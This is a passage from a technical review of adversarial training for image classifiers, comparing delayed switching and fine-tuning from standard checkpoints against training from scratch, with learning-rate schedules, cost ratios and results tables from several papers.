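| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 37.0% → 40.4% | 73.8% → 72.8% |
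| the same, stopped early | 1.9 → 0.9 | 40.6% → 41.1% | 71.0% → 69.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 15.2% → 15.2% | 44.2% → 46.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.6 → 1.4 | 14.2% → 14.2% | 44.7% → 46.7% |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 2.2 → 1.9 | 91.4% → 91.9% | 98.2% → 98.2% |

Delaying the switch to adversarial examples improved the wide network on every measure, but results for the smaller networks were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the delay lowered their clean accuracy by about one point, and ResNet-50's only benefit was shorter training time. On CIFAR-100, it raised their clean accuracy by two points and didn't change their robustness.

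When the fine-tuned run and the baseline both stop early, ResNet-18 gains half a point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and WRN-28-10 gains 4.4 points. Without early stopping, ResNet-18 gains 3.4 points and WRN-28-10 gains 1.2, but most of ResNet-18's gain comes from robust overfitting in the baseline.

The wide network's training schedule can be inferred from the times. Standard training took 2.2 hours for 155 epochs, so $r$ is 14.7/2.2, or about 6.7. A saving of 46.9% then corresponds to a switch at about epoch 85. The early-stopped runs both ended at around epoch 115, so the delayed one had only about 30 adversarial epochs. Stopping early removes epochs from the slower, adversarial part of the run, which raises the saving to 62.4%.

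Those 30 epochs of normal training gave the best robust accuracy of all the CIFAR-10 runs in the table, but the baseline was not strong. Gupta and colleagues stop a run after the first cut in the learning rate, once the loss on unmodified test images comes within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs. This rule does not use robust accuracy, so it can easily miss the peak. Under twenty-step PGD, their early-stopped networks scored 47.8% without the delay and 51.9% with it, while Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint of the same architecture scored 57.7%. Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned network scored 51.7%, almost the same as the delayed network.

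Stronger versions of PGD don't change the ranking on CIFAR-10 much. With 100 steps, the full-length wide networks fell to 46.5% and 47.4%, and at a budget of 12/255 they were practically tied. On MNIST, the delayed network was far more accurate than the other when the attack exceeded the training budget. At 0.36 it classified 62.2% of the images correctly, compared with 13.4% for the other. Gupta and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. They repeated the wide-network runs from different random initial weights and plotted similar curves, but the table gives single values with no spread, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

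They also tried a schedule they describe as roughly half the original length. Training took 9.5 hours without the delay and 6.8 hours with it, a saving of 28%, and the delayed network was almost two points more robust. If all the settings had been halved, the saving should have stayed near 47%. The times fit a run of about 100 epochs with a switch around epoch 33, so the test is weaker evidence about a long standard phase than it first appears.

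### Later tests

Three later papers repeat the comparison on CIFAR-10 with different networks, schedules and attacks. As before, the figure for the fully adversarial run comes first.

| Test | Standard epochs | Time saved | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, ResNet-50 | 100 of 200 | 45% | 86.60% → 86.82% | 46.26% → 43.08% (PGD) |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 100 of 200 | 36% | 81.93% → 81.23% | 50.50% → 49.02% (AutoAttack) |
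| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 140 of 200 | 51% | 81.93% → 81.43% | 50.50% → 47.20% (AutoAttack) |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 of 100 | 17% | 70.16% → 72.97% | 36.23% → 36.21% (AutoAttack) |

The second and third rows are the most informative. In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked how a network's response to training changes over time and found that standard and adversarial training have similar effects until the first cut in the learning rate. They therefore replaced the early adversarial epochs with standard ones and tested six switch points. The accuracies in their table are for TE, a variant of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting.

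Every delay reduced robustness. The loss under AutoAttack was 1.1 points for a switch at epoch 90, 1.5 at epoch 100 and 3.3 at epoch 140. Switching at epoch 150, when the learning rate falls for the second time, reduced robustness by 6.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.7. Li and colleagues call the moderate losses acceptable and recommend switching between epochs 110 and 140. Whether a loss of two or three points is acceptable depends on the user. PGD also understates the loss. For the switch at epoch 140, it was 2.4 points under twenty-step PGD, compared with 3.3 under AutoAttack.

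The paper reports standard deviations for the delayed runs, mostly 0.1 points under AutoAttack but 0.57 for the switch at epoch 140. It reports none for the baseline and doesn't give the number of seeds. A three-point loss is still much larger than the reported deviations.

TE matters for the comparison with Gupta and colleagues because it limits overfitting. Overfitting had made their full-length baselines less robust by the last epoch, and it did less damage to delayed runs, which had fewer adversarial epochs. Against a baseline that doesn't overfit, a delayed run loses this advantage and ends up slightly less robust. This explanation doesn't fit Gupta and colleagues' early-stopped wide network, where the delayed run's lead grew.

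Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, found the largest drop in robust accuracy, 3.2 points, from switching halfway through training. With early stopping, the drop was 1.4 points (46.33% against 44.93%). The switch came at epoch 100, after the learning rate had first fallen at epoch 60. This goes against the advice of Gupta and colleagues, so the result may be unfair to their method. All accuracies are single values under PGD.

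Gong's main interest was a cheaper attack that can be combined with the delay. An ordinary PGD attack computes a new gradient at every step. Gong computes the gradient $g$ once, at the unmodified image, and estimates the later ones with a Taylor expansion:

$$\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta) \approx g + H\delta, \qquad H \approx g g^{\top}$$

Here $H$ stands for the second derivatives of the loss, which take too much compute to calculate directly. Substituting the second expression into the first gives $(1 + g^{\top}\delta)\,g$, a multiple of $g$. Unless that factor becomes negative, all ten steps of 1/255 go in the same direction and together equal a single step of 10/255 from a random start. That is Wong and colleagues' single-step attack with the same step size, so the combination is in effect delayed training with FGSM, a consequence of the approximation that Gong doesn't discuss.

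Delaying the switch to adversarial examples cut training time from 563 minutes for the full PGD run to 307. Using a faster attack alone took 277 minutes, and combining the two took 159. The combination's robust accuracy was 42.32%, nearly four points below the baseline, while its clean accuracy was about two points higher. Adding early stopping cut the time to 119 minutes and raised robust accuracy slightly, to 42.73%.

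Wang and colleagues use the shortest standard phase and report the most favourable trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In three tables, they compare plain adversarial training with their delayed version on CIFAR-10. The delay raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 2.8 points in all three and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.02, +0.45 and +0.87 points. It also raised AutoAttack accuracy for three other forms of adversarial training, but lowered it by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points on MNIST.

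The reported results have no error bars or seed counts. The baseline's accuracy under AutoAttack varies between 35.70% and 36.25% from table to table, so gains of half a point are hard to tell from noise. The more serious problem is that the baseline is weak. Pan and Yao's 100-epoch PGD run reached 50.49%, about 14 points higher than any of these results, so an improvement on this baseline may not carry over to a well-tuned one.

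Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the standard phase. Robust accuracy was 40.13% with no standard epochs and stayed within 0.3 points of that with up to 30 standard epochs out of 100. It then fell to 39.11% at 40 epochs, 36.8% at 50 and 35.06% at 60, and clean accuracy fell as well. They conclude that a standard phase of 10 to 30% of the run is best. Gupta and colleagues trained normally for up to 55% of the run without losing accuracy. The learning rate probably accounts for much of this difference, because Wang and colleagues lower it from the first epoch, while Gupta and colleagues hold it constant for 100 epochs. A percentage from one paper is therefore a poor guide for a run with a different learning rate schedule.

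### What the cost ratio turns out to be

Counting passes through the network gives $r = K+1$ for a $K$-step attack. The measured values are often far from that:

| Timings from | Network | $K+1$ | Measured $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 11 | 6.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 11 | 6.2 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 11 | 3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 21 | 6.4 |
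| Gong | ResNet-18 | 11 | 11.1 |
| Gong | ResNet-50 | 11 | 13.7 |
| Gong | WRN-28-4 | 11 | 14.3 |

A simple model explains the low values. Suppose an epoch has a fixed overhead $o$ for loading images, updating weights and so on, and one forward and backward pass over all the data takes time $p$. Then

$$r = \frac{o + (K+1)\,p}{o + p}$$

Without overhead, an adversarial epoch takes $K+1$ times as long as a standard one, and any overhead lowers this ratio. Li and colleagues measured 25 seconds for a standard epoch and 90 for an adversarial one. The ten extra pairs of passes took 65 seconds, so the time per pair, $p$, is 6.5 seconds and the overhead, $o$, is 18.5 seconds, about three quarters of the standard epoch. Wang and colleagues' times of 19.25 and 123.85 seconds give nearly the same share. An overhead this large is plausible for small images on a fast graphics card, which may well spend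 much of a standard epoch waiting for data.

Attack steps can also take less compute than the count implies, because an attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Leaving out the weight gradients saves roughly a third of the work in each step. That alone would lower $r$ for a ten-step attack from 11 to about 7.7, not far above Gupta and colleagues' values.

Gong's ratios exceed $K+1$, so $K+1$ is not a strict upper limit. For ResNet-50, one attack step took about 39 milliseconds per batch, while a complete standard update took about 31. Gong doesn't explain why the attack step was slower. The ratio $r$ depends on the code and the machine as well as the attack. Anyone planning a run can measure it in two epochs.

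### Why the saving stays well below tenfold

If an adversarial epoch takes $r$ times as long as a standard one, replacing a fraction $f$ of the adversarial epochs in a fixed-length run with standard ones saves $f(1 - 1/r)$ of the training time. With $r = 3.6$, switching at epoch 100 or 140 of 200 should leave 63.9% or 49.4% of the original time, and Li and colleagues report 63.88% and 49.44%. With $r = 6.43$, replacing 10, 20 or 30 of 100 epochs should save 8.4%, 16.9% or 25.3%, and Wang and colleagues report 8.45%, 16.89% and 25.34%.

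The match is so close because both groups calculated their totals from the time per epoch, as the formula does. Gong's measured times are a better test. The formula predicts a saving of 46.4% for the delayed ResNet-50 run, and the measured saving was 45.5%. When delayed training is combined with the faster attack, adding the times for 100 standard epochs and 100 adversarial epochs gives 159 minutes, exactly the reported time.

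Under this formula, the saving is always smaller than $f$, so switching halfway through makes the run less than twice as fast, however much compute the attack takes. A tenfold speed-up requires a 90% saving, which is impossible at $r = 6.7$ because even a run with no adversarial epochs would save only 85%. At Gong's $r = 13.7$, 194 of 200 epochs would have to be standard, and Li and colleagues lost more than seven points of robust accuracy with 160 standard epochs.

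Larger savings require more than a delayed switch to adversarial examples. Early stopping cut the training time of Gupta and colleagues' wide network from 14.7 hours to 4.1, a factor of 3.6, and Gong's combination of delay, early stopping and an attack that needs less compute achieved a factor of 4.7. Jeddi and colleagues' tenfold figure leaves out the standard training phase, which is always part of the total in a delayed run.

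## The learning-rate schedule of the adversarial phase

The learning rate strongly affects how late a run can switch to adversarial examples. If the rate stays very low, ten adversarial epochs barely change a standard network and leave it vulnerable. If it starts high, the first updates can destroy features that took many standard epochs to learn. If training continues long after the rate has fallen, robust overfitting sets in. A fine-tuning schedule has to avoid all three problems within a few epochs.

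### Slow start, fast decay

Jeddi and colleagues call their ten-epoch schedule "slow start, fast decay". According to the formula in their workshop version, the rate $\eta_e$ in epoch $e$ is

$$\eta_e = \begin{cases} 0.0001\,e & 1 \le e \le 5 \\[4pt] \dfrac{0.0005}{2^{\,e-5}} & 6 \le e \le 10 \end{cases}$$

The learning rate starts low to limit catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned from old data when it trains on a new kind. Small first updates should let the network learn from the adversarial examples gradually and keep most of its accuracy on clean images. The learning rate then decays quickly, which leaves little time for overfitting.

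Adding up the learning rates at each step gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move over the run. The measure is rough because updates in opposite directions cancel out.

| Epoch | Learning rate | Share of the sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 10.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 15.1% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 20.2% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 25.2% | 75.6% |
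| 6 | 0.00025 | 12.6% | 88.2% |
| 7 | 0.000125 | 6.3% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 0.0000625 | 3.1% | 97.6% |
| 9 | 0.0000313 | 1.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 0.0000156 | 0.8% | 100% |

In epoch 1, the standard network gets nearly every attacked image wrong, so the loss is at its highest, but the learning rate is only a fifth of its peak. Half of the possible movement of the weights happens by the end of epoch 4, and another quarter happens in epoch 5. From epoch 6 on, the updates shrink quickly. The last three epochs use 30% of the compute and contribute 5.5% of the possible movement. They may still be worth running, since robust accuracy often rises when the learning rate falls, but Jeddi and colleagues report only the final accuracy, so their results don't show whether seven epochs would be enough.

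### The plateau experiment

The fast decay comes from an experiment by Jeddi and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 six times. Each run kept the learning rate constant except for halving it every 100, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 epochs. Longer intervals between halvings raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

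They conclude that long plateaus contribute to overfitting. The six runs also differ in how much training they contain, however. If a run starts at rate $\eta_0$ and each plateau lasts $i$ epochs, the rates add up to

$$i\,\eta_0\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right) = 2\,i\,\eta_0$$

if the run is long enough. Plateaus of 100 epochs therefore allow up to 100 times as much movement as plateaus of one epoch. With one-epoch plateaus the rate is below 1% of its starting value after seven epochs, and training has practically stopped. The good result for short plateaus may thus be early stopping under another name. To separate the two, Jeddi and colleagues would have had to compare the best checkpoint of each run, and they don't discuss that comparison. They don't give the starting rate either.

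The slow start has even less support, because all six runs began at their highest learning rate and neither version of the paper compares the final schedule with one that leaves out the epochs in which the rate rises.

### Switching after the rate has fallen

Jeddi and colleagues got a usable network from fully converged weights, which Gupta and colleagues ruled out after their late switches did worse. The schedule of Gupta and colleagues, however, left a late switch very little room. The rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epochs 100, 105 and 150, in a run of 155 epochs. The number of adversarial epochs at each rate follows from that:

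| Switch after epoch | At 0.1 | At 0.01 | At 0.001 | At 0.0001 | Sum of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 102 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.076 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 0.031 |

Moving the switch from epoch 85 to epoch 102 removed only 17 adversarial epochs but cut the sum of the learning rates by a factor of 21. Gupta and colleagues blame the lower rate, which they say prevents the network from adapting to the new examples. This is a good reason not to continue at a low rate after the switch, but it doesn't rule out starting from a converged checkpoint and raising the rate again.

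The 2023 results from Li, Li and colleagues fit this explanation, since the loss of robust accuracy doubled when they delayed the switch until the second learning-rate cut.

Whether the rate went up in Jeddi and colleagues' experiment is less obvious than it looks. Their standard phase used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest common optimizer, with a rate that started at 0.1 and dropped to a fifth of its value three times, so it ended at 0.0008. Fine-tuning peaked at 0.0005, which is lower. But they fine-tuned with Adam, an optimizer that rescales every update, and the same number means something quite different there:

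$$\text{SGD: } \Delta\theta = -\eta\,u \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $u$ is a decaying sum of past gradients, $m$ is a running average of the gradients and $v$ is a running average of their squares. Adam also adds a tiny constant to the denominator. If a weight's gradient stays at $g$, then $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1 and Adam moves the weight by $\eta$ however small $g$ is. SGD with the usual momentum of 0.9 moves it by $10\,\eta g$.

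For SGD with a learning rate of 0.0008 to move a weight by 0.0005, the gradient would have to be about 0.06. If all roughly 36 million weights in WRN-28-10 had gradients of that size, the full gradient would have a length of about 380, far more than is usual in training. So the change to Adam very probably made the updates larger, even though the learning rate went down.

This makes the two results compatible, but neither group ran the experiment that would confirm it. Jeddi and colleagues changed the optimizer and the learning rate together, and Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule never raises the rate after a late switch. A proper test would fine-tune copies of one converged checkpoint for the same number of epochs, using SGD at the old low rate, SGD at a raised rate, and Adam at several rates.

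Experiments on larger networks give good indirect evidence that a low learning rate spoiled the late switches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, began adversarial training from fully trained standard networks and raised the rate again. In all six network designs they compared, the result was more robust than the same adversarial training from random weights. Converged weights can therefore be a suitable starting point. The effect of the low rate on the late switches is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

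### Adam, SGD and a fresh start for the optimizer

An optimizer stores information about past gradients, and anyone who switches to adversarial training in the middle of a run has to decide whether to reset it. With SGD the decision hardly matters, because at a momentum of 0.9 only 12% of the old gradient sum is left after 20 updates, which is a small part of one epoch.

With Adam, it can matter whether the optimizer state is kept or reset, because $v$ usually averages over about a thousand updates, far more than $m$ does. Towards the end of standard training the gradients are small, and so is $v$. If the switch to adversarial training makes a weight's gradient ten times larger, $m$ catches up within a few dozen updates, but $v$ takes much longer. With the usual settings, the weight is moving at about five times the nominal rate after 20 updates. The network thus takes its largest steps early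 in the adversarial phase, when a slow start is supposed to protect it. Resetting the state prevents this, because Adam corrects for the missing history and the first update has the nominal size.

In their MNIST runs, Gupta and colleagues reset both Adam's state and its learning rate after the switch, but they give no comparison with a run that kept the old state. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually gets the weights without the optimizer state, so the reset happens anyway. Singh and colleagues also shortened the memory of $v$ to about 20 updates, which in the same example would reduce the overshoot from a factor of five to about 10%.

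A learning rate can't be copied between SGD and Adam. Adam at SGD's customary 0.1 would move many weights by up to 0.1 in a single update and ruin the network. Jeddi and colleagues report no SGD fine-tuning, so their results don't show that Adam gives better robustness than SGD from a standard checkpoint. Their choice of optimizer may matter a lot or hardly at all.

### Schedules for training from random weights

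The cyclic schedule of Wong and colleagues has a similar shape. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) gives the values for a 30-epoch version, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to 0.2 over 12 epochs and returns to zero over the remaining 18. Wong and colleagues set the maximum learning rate as high as they could without making the training loss diverge.

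That rule makes sense for random weights, which contain nothing worth keeping, but it is riskier for a standard checkpoint. A learning rate can be low enough for the loss to keep falling and still high enough to erase most of the checkpoint's features. The run would then amount to short training from random weights, and the standard phase would have contributed little.

Rice and colleagues compared the cyclic schedule with four others on CIFAR-10. The simplest one, which holds the rate at 0.1 and cuts it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, reached the highest peak robust accuracy. The sudden cut produced a jump in robust accuracy that none of the smoother schedules matched. Robust overfitting occurred under all five schedules. Lengthening the cyclic schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

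The length of the run seems to matter more than the shape of the schedule for preventing overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained with single-step attacks and a cyclic schedule for only 50 epochs and ended with 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 46.3% of the best checkpoint from a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate cuts. The short run finished at its peak, so it needed no early stopping. But they had to choose its length carefully, because fewer epochs left the network undertrained and more brought the overfitting back. Jeddi and colleagues' fast decay probably works the same way, and their ten epochs may not be the right length for another network or dataset.

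Rice and colleagues also tuned the schedule with sudden cuts. Making the first cut at epoch 60 instead of 100 lowered the best robust accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the accuracy to 54.0%, while starting at 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered it to 49.0%. Sensible changes to the schedule therefore shift robust accuracy by about a point, but a poor choice can lower it by several.

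The sensible range of learning rates also depends on the loss function. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a rescaled squared error and could no longer train at a starting rate of 0.1, apparently because the gradients exploded, but could train at 0.001. Liu also found that a cyclic schedule reduced robust overfitting when combined with a squared-error loss or with random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image.

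### Longer schedules from standard checkpoints

Singh and colleagues used a schedule that is common for large image networks. For a run of $N$ epochs, the rate rises linearly to $\eta_{\max}$ over the first $w$ epochs and then follows half a cosine wave down towards zero:

$$\eta_e = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(e - w)}{N - w}\right) \qquad e \ge w$$

The maximum learning rate $\eta_{\max}$ was 0.001, and the optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. The rate peaked at epoch 10 of 50 in the short runs and at epoch 20 of 300 in the long ones. In the 50-epoch runs, it fell to half the peak by epoch 30 and to 15% of the peak by epoch 40.

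Singh and colleagues' schedule involves much more training than Jeddi and colleagues'. The peak learning rate is twice as high, and the rates add up to about 0.025 over 50 epochs, more than twelve times the sum for Jeddi and colleagues' ten-epoch run. Singh and colleagues took the peak from the range that others use to train such networks from random weights. They treat the standard checkpoint as a better starting point for a full training run, and they note that earlier attempts at short fine-tuning had not reached the robustness of full adversarial training.

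They used a much lower peak learning rate for networks that were already robust. To raise the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, they trained for 25 more epochs with a peak of 0.0001, a tenth of the earlier value. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also uses a lower rate for fine-tuning, with SGD starting at 0.1 in initial training and using 0.001 in fine-tuning. These choices don't prove that the lower rate is best, but they fit the idea that a robust network needs to change less. A fine-tuning rate copied from work on robust checkpoints may therefore be too low for a standard one.

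Varying the perturbation budget is another way to introduce a network to adversarial training gradually. Fine-tuning usually keeps the budget at its final value in every epoch, but Ngnawé and colleagues change it on a schedule.

### What other ten-epoch schedules would do

Keeping Jeddi and colleagues' optimizer but holding the learning rate at 0.00002 throughout would cut the sum of the rates over ten epochs to a tenth of the original. Matching the original sum would take 99 epochs, which would eliminate the compute saving. After only ten epochs, the network would probably have gained little robustness. Clean accuracy might also fall, because a network can lose its old solution without moving far enough to find a good new one. Gupta and colleagues saw both clean and robust accuracy suffer when they switched to adversarial training at a low learning rate.

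A constant rate of 0.0005 would be too high at both the start and the end. The first epoch would run at five times the intended rate while the loss is highest, so the risk of forgetting is greatest then. The network might recover over the next nine epochs, but it would still finish at the full rate and never settle. Tuning by Rice and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this could lose. When they cut the rate only to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the best robust accuracy dropped from 53.3% to 50.7%.

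The third variant keeps the original ten epochs and adds 90 more at the final rate of 0.0000156. Each extra epoch moves the weights very little, but the 90 together add 71% to the sum of the rates and make the run ten times as long. Overfitting might be milder than in ordinary long runs, which use higher rates.

A long plateau is even riskier with a single-step attack. Li, Jana and colleagues ran single-step training from random weights with 25 different seeds, on a 100-epoch schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75. Every run collapsed from catastrophic overfitting before epoch 70. They suspect that a small learning rate makes this collapse more likely, and a fine-tuning schedule keeps the rate small for much of the run.

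## Whether fine-tuned models match training from scratch on the same task

Whether a fine-tuned network matches one trained from scratch depends on what the comparison holds equal. Let $F(S, A)$ be the robust accuracy after $S$ standard epochs followed by $A$ adversarial ones, and let $R(N)$ be the robust accuracy after $N$ adversarial epochs from random weights. As before, one adversarial epoch costs as much as $r$ standard ones. "Match" can then mean any of the following:

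- Equal adversarial epochs: $F(S, A)$ against $R(A)$. This suits someone who downloads a checkpoint and spends nothing on $S$.
- Equal total compute: $F(S, A)$ against $R(A + S/r)$, because $S$ standard epochs would pay for $S/r$ more adversarial ones.
- The best that either method can reach: the highest $F$ against the highest $R$, whatever the length and schedule.

A fine-tuned model can easily outperform a model trained from scratch for the same number of adversarial epochs and still do worse than one trained with the same total compute. At equal total compute, the model trained from scratch gets more adversarial epochs, which usually improve it. Nearly all the direct evidence compares models at equal adversarial epochs.

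### Fifty adversarial epochs on ImageNet

The most careful comparison is the ImageNet study by Singh and colleagues. They adversarially trained six networks for 50 epochs, once from random weights and once from standard checkpoints. Both times they used a two-step attack with a budget of 4/255, with random cropping as the only augmentation. They tested the networks with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images.

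ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. The isotropic ConvNeXt lies between them because it uses convolutions but cuts the image into patches at the start, as a transformer does. Singh and colleagues also tried each design with a convolutional stem, which replaces the patch-cutting layer with a few small convolution layers. The table gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The second-to-last column adds heavy augmentation (strong random changes to the training images), and the last column also adds a longer run. Both columns start from standard checkpoints.

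| Network | Random weights, 50 epochs | Standard checkpoint, 50 epochs | With heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | With heavy augmentation, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% (64.0%) | 41.6% (69.4%) | 46.5% (71.0%) | 48.6% (72.4%) |
| ConvNeXt-T, stem | 37.6% (64.2%) | 42.2% (69.1%) | 47.5% (69.1%) | 49.5% (72.7%) |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% (60.5%) | 38.9% (68.0%) | 38.5% (64.5%) | 44.2% (69.0%) |
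| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, stem | 33.5% (62.1%) | 41.8% (69.5%) | 42.1% (69.5%) | 45.9% (70.2%) |
| ViT-S | 31.8% (61.5%) | 39.1% (66.8%) | 39.2% (65.2%) | 44.0% (69.2%) |
| ViT-S, stem | 34.4% (62.8%) | 44.3% (71.2%) | 44.0% (69.9%) | 48.1% (72.5%) |

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, starting from a standard checkpoint instead of random weights raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4. With 5,000 test images, the sampling error of a single figure is about 0.7 points, too small to explain the gains in these runs, but they don't report how much results vary across seeds. Robust overfitting can't explain the gains either, because they kept the most robust checkpoint of each run, which they chose on 4,000 separate images.

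At equal adversarial epochs, fine-tuning clearly does better here than training from scratch. Two details limit how general this result is. First, fifty epochs is a short run for training networks of this kind from random weights. The isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S, which are harder to train, gained the most from the checkpoint, as one would expect if it mainly makes up for missing training time. Second, the standard checkpoints had been trained with heavy augmentation, so the fine-tuned networks benefited indirectly from augmentation that the networks trained from scratch never had.

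The checkpoint's effect was less consistent on attacks not used in training. Singh and colleagues also tested perturbations limited by their Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) instead of the largest change to a pixel value. Starting from the checkpoint raised accuracy under this attack by 13.5 points for the plain ConvNeXt-T and lowered it by one point for the plain ViT-S.

Vision transformers gained even more from pretraining. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, for 40 adversarial epochs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Starting from random weights, the model underfit and classified only about 30% of the attacked training images correctly. Standard pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points, averaged over two pretraining datasets. Part of this gain may come from training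 on ImageNet images in addition to CIFAR-10.

Mo and colleagues needed gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient in each update, to keep training stable even when they started from standard weights. Without it, the gradients of the pretrained ViT-B exploded at the start of training, and the network ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

### Heavy augmentation and longer runs

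Singh and colleagues' heavy augmentation blends pairs of images, pastes parts of one image into another, erases random areas and applies random distortions. Standard training of modern networks relies on such changes, but they often make adversarial training fail. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that the usual recipe with strong augmentation worked poorly for adversarial training of transformers. They settled on random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes.

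Singh and colleagues also failed to train a ConvNeXt adversarially from random weights with heavy augmentation. When they started from a standard checkpoint, they could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch. The augmentation raised the robust accuracy of both versions of ConvNeXt-T by about five points, but changed that of the other four networks by less than half a point over 50 epochs.

However, heavy augmentation doesn't always require a checkpoint. Singh and colleagues cite a ViT-B that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, apparently from random weights. They note that such a long run can raise the learning rate more gradually at the start. They establish only that a checkpoint makes heavy augmentation usable for small networks in short runs.

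Going from 50 to 300 epochs added another 2.0 to 5.7 points, so even the networks that started from good standard weights still had much to gain after 50 adversarial epochs. Mo and colleagues had found no benefit from doubling their runs from 40 to 80 epochs, and Singh and colleagues note the disagreement. Dataset size probably explains much of the disagreement. CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet subset that Mo and colleagues used are small enough for a network to overfit quickly, while the full ImageNet is far larger.

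Singh and colleagues used the longer 300-epoch runs only for networks that started from checkpoints, so their table doesn't show how much of the initial gap would have closed if the randomly initialized networks had also trained that long.

### What a short adversarial phase reaches

Singh and colleagues say that short fine-tuning had not matched full adversarial training, and they cite two papers. In the first, a ten-epoch study by Jeddi and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network was about six points less robust than an early-stopped network of the same design. The second is Croce and Hein (2021), *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*.

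Croce and Hein mainly fine-tuned checkpoints that were already robust. They wanted networks to resist three kinds of perturbation at once: those limited by their largest single change, by their Euclidean length, or by the sum of their absolute changes. An image counts as robustly classified only if attacks of all three kinds fail. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained against only the first kind scored 7.7% on this measure. Three more epochs with their method raised the score to 42.2%, almost the same as the 42.4% from 80 epochs of training from scratch.

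They then fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 in the same way for three epochs, and both clean accuracy and robustness to the three attacks were significantly lower. Even with up to 15 epochs of fine-tuning, clean accuracy fell far below its original level, and the network remained less robust than those that started from a robust checkpoint.

This test is harder than Jeddi and colleagues' because the network starts with no robustness and has to learn three kinds. The learning rate may also have contributed to the poor result. It started at its maximum of 0.01 or 0.05, with no initial period at a lower rate for the standard network. In the three-epoch runs, it then fell tenfold after each epoch. Still, the result agrees with Singh and colleagues' remark.

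*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) gives better evidence on the length of the adversarial phase. All the networks trained for the study started this phase from standard weights. Croce and Hein compared many architectures using 16 epochs and a single-step attack, then trained three of them for 100 epochs with more attack steps. The perturbation budget was again 4/255 on ImageNet.

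ConvNeXt-T reached 37.9% robust accuracy in the short phase and 46.2% in the long one. A ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function reached 29.6% and 36.7%. The long phase needed about nine times as many passes through the network and added seven or eight points. Other settings also differed between the phases, but the extra attack step probably accounts for little of the gain, since a second step added only 1.1 points when Singh and colleagues compared one step with two over 50 epochs.

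These robust accuracies come from tests on 1,000 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. When Croce and Hein retested some of the networks with the full set, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The gap between short and long phases is therefore much too large for the choice of test to explain.

### Counting the checkpoint's own training

Singh and colleagues measure cost as the number of forward and backward passes for each training image. With a two-step attack, each adversarial epoch takes three, so their 50-epoch runs took 150. They leave out the passes needed to train the checkpoint and don't state how long that training lasted. Mo and colleagues give 300 epochs as the usual length of standard training for Swin, a comparable transformer. On that assumption, the total is

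$$50 \times 3 + 300 = 450 = 150 \times 3$$

The same compute would be enough for 150 adversarial epochs from random weights, 100 more than the baseline had. A claim that fine-tuning matches training from scratch at equal total compute would require comparing the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T's 41.6% with the result of that 150-epoch run. Singh and colleagues report no such run in their main text or appendices, so the question remains open. The omission is understandable, since their experiments already took about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours.

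The compute used to train the checkpoint matters much less when the attack has many steps. With a ten-step attack, $r$ is 11 by the same count, so the compute for 300 standard epochs would be enough for only 27 more adversarial epochs.

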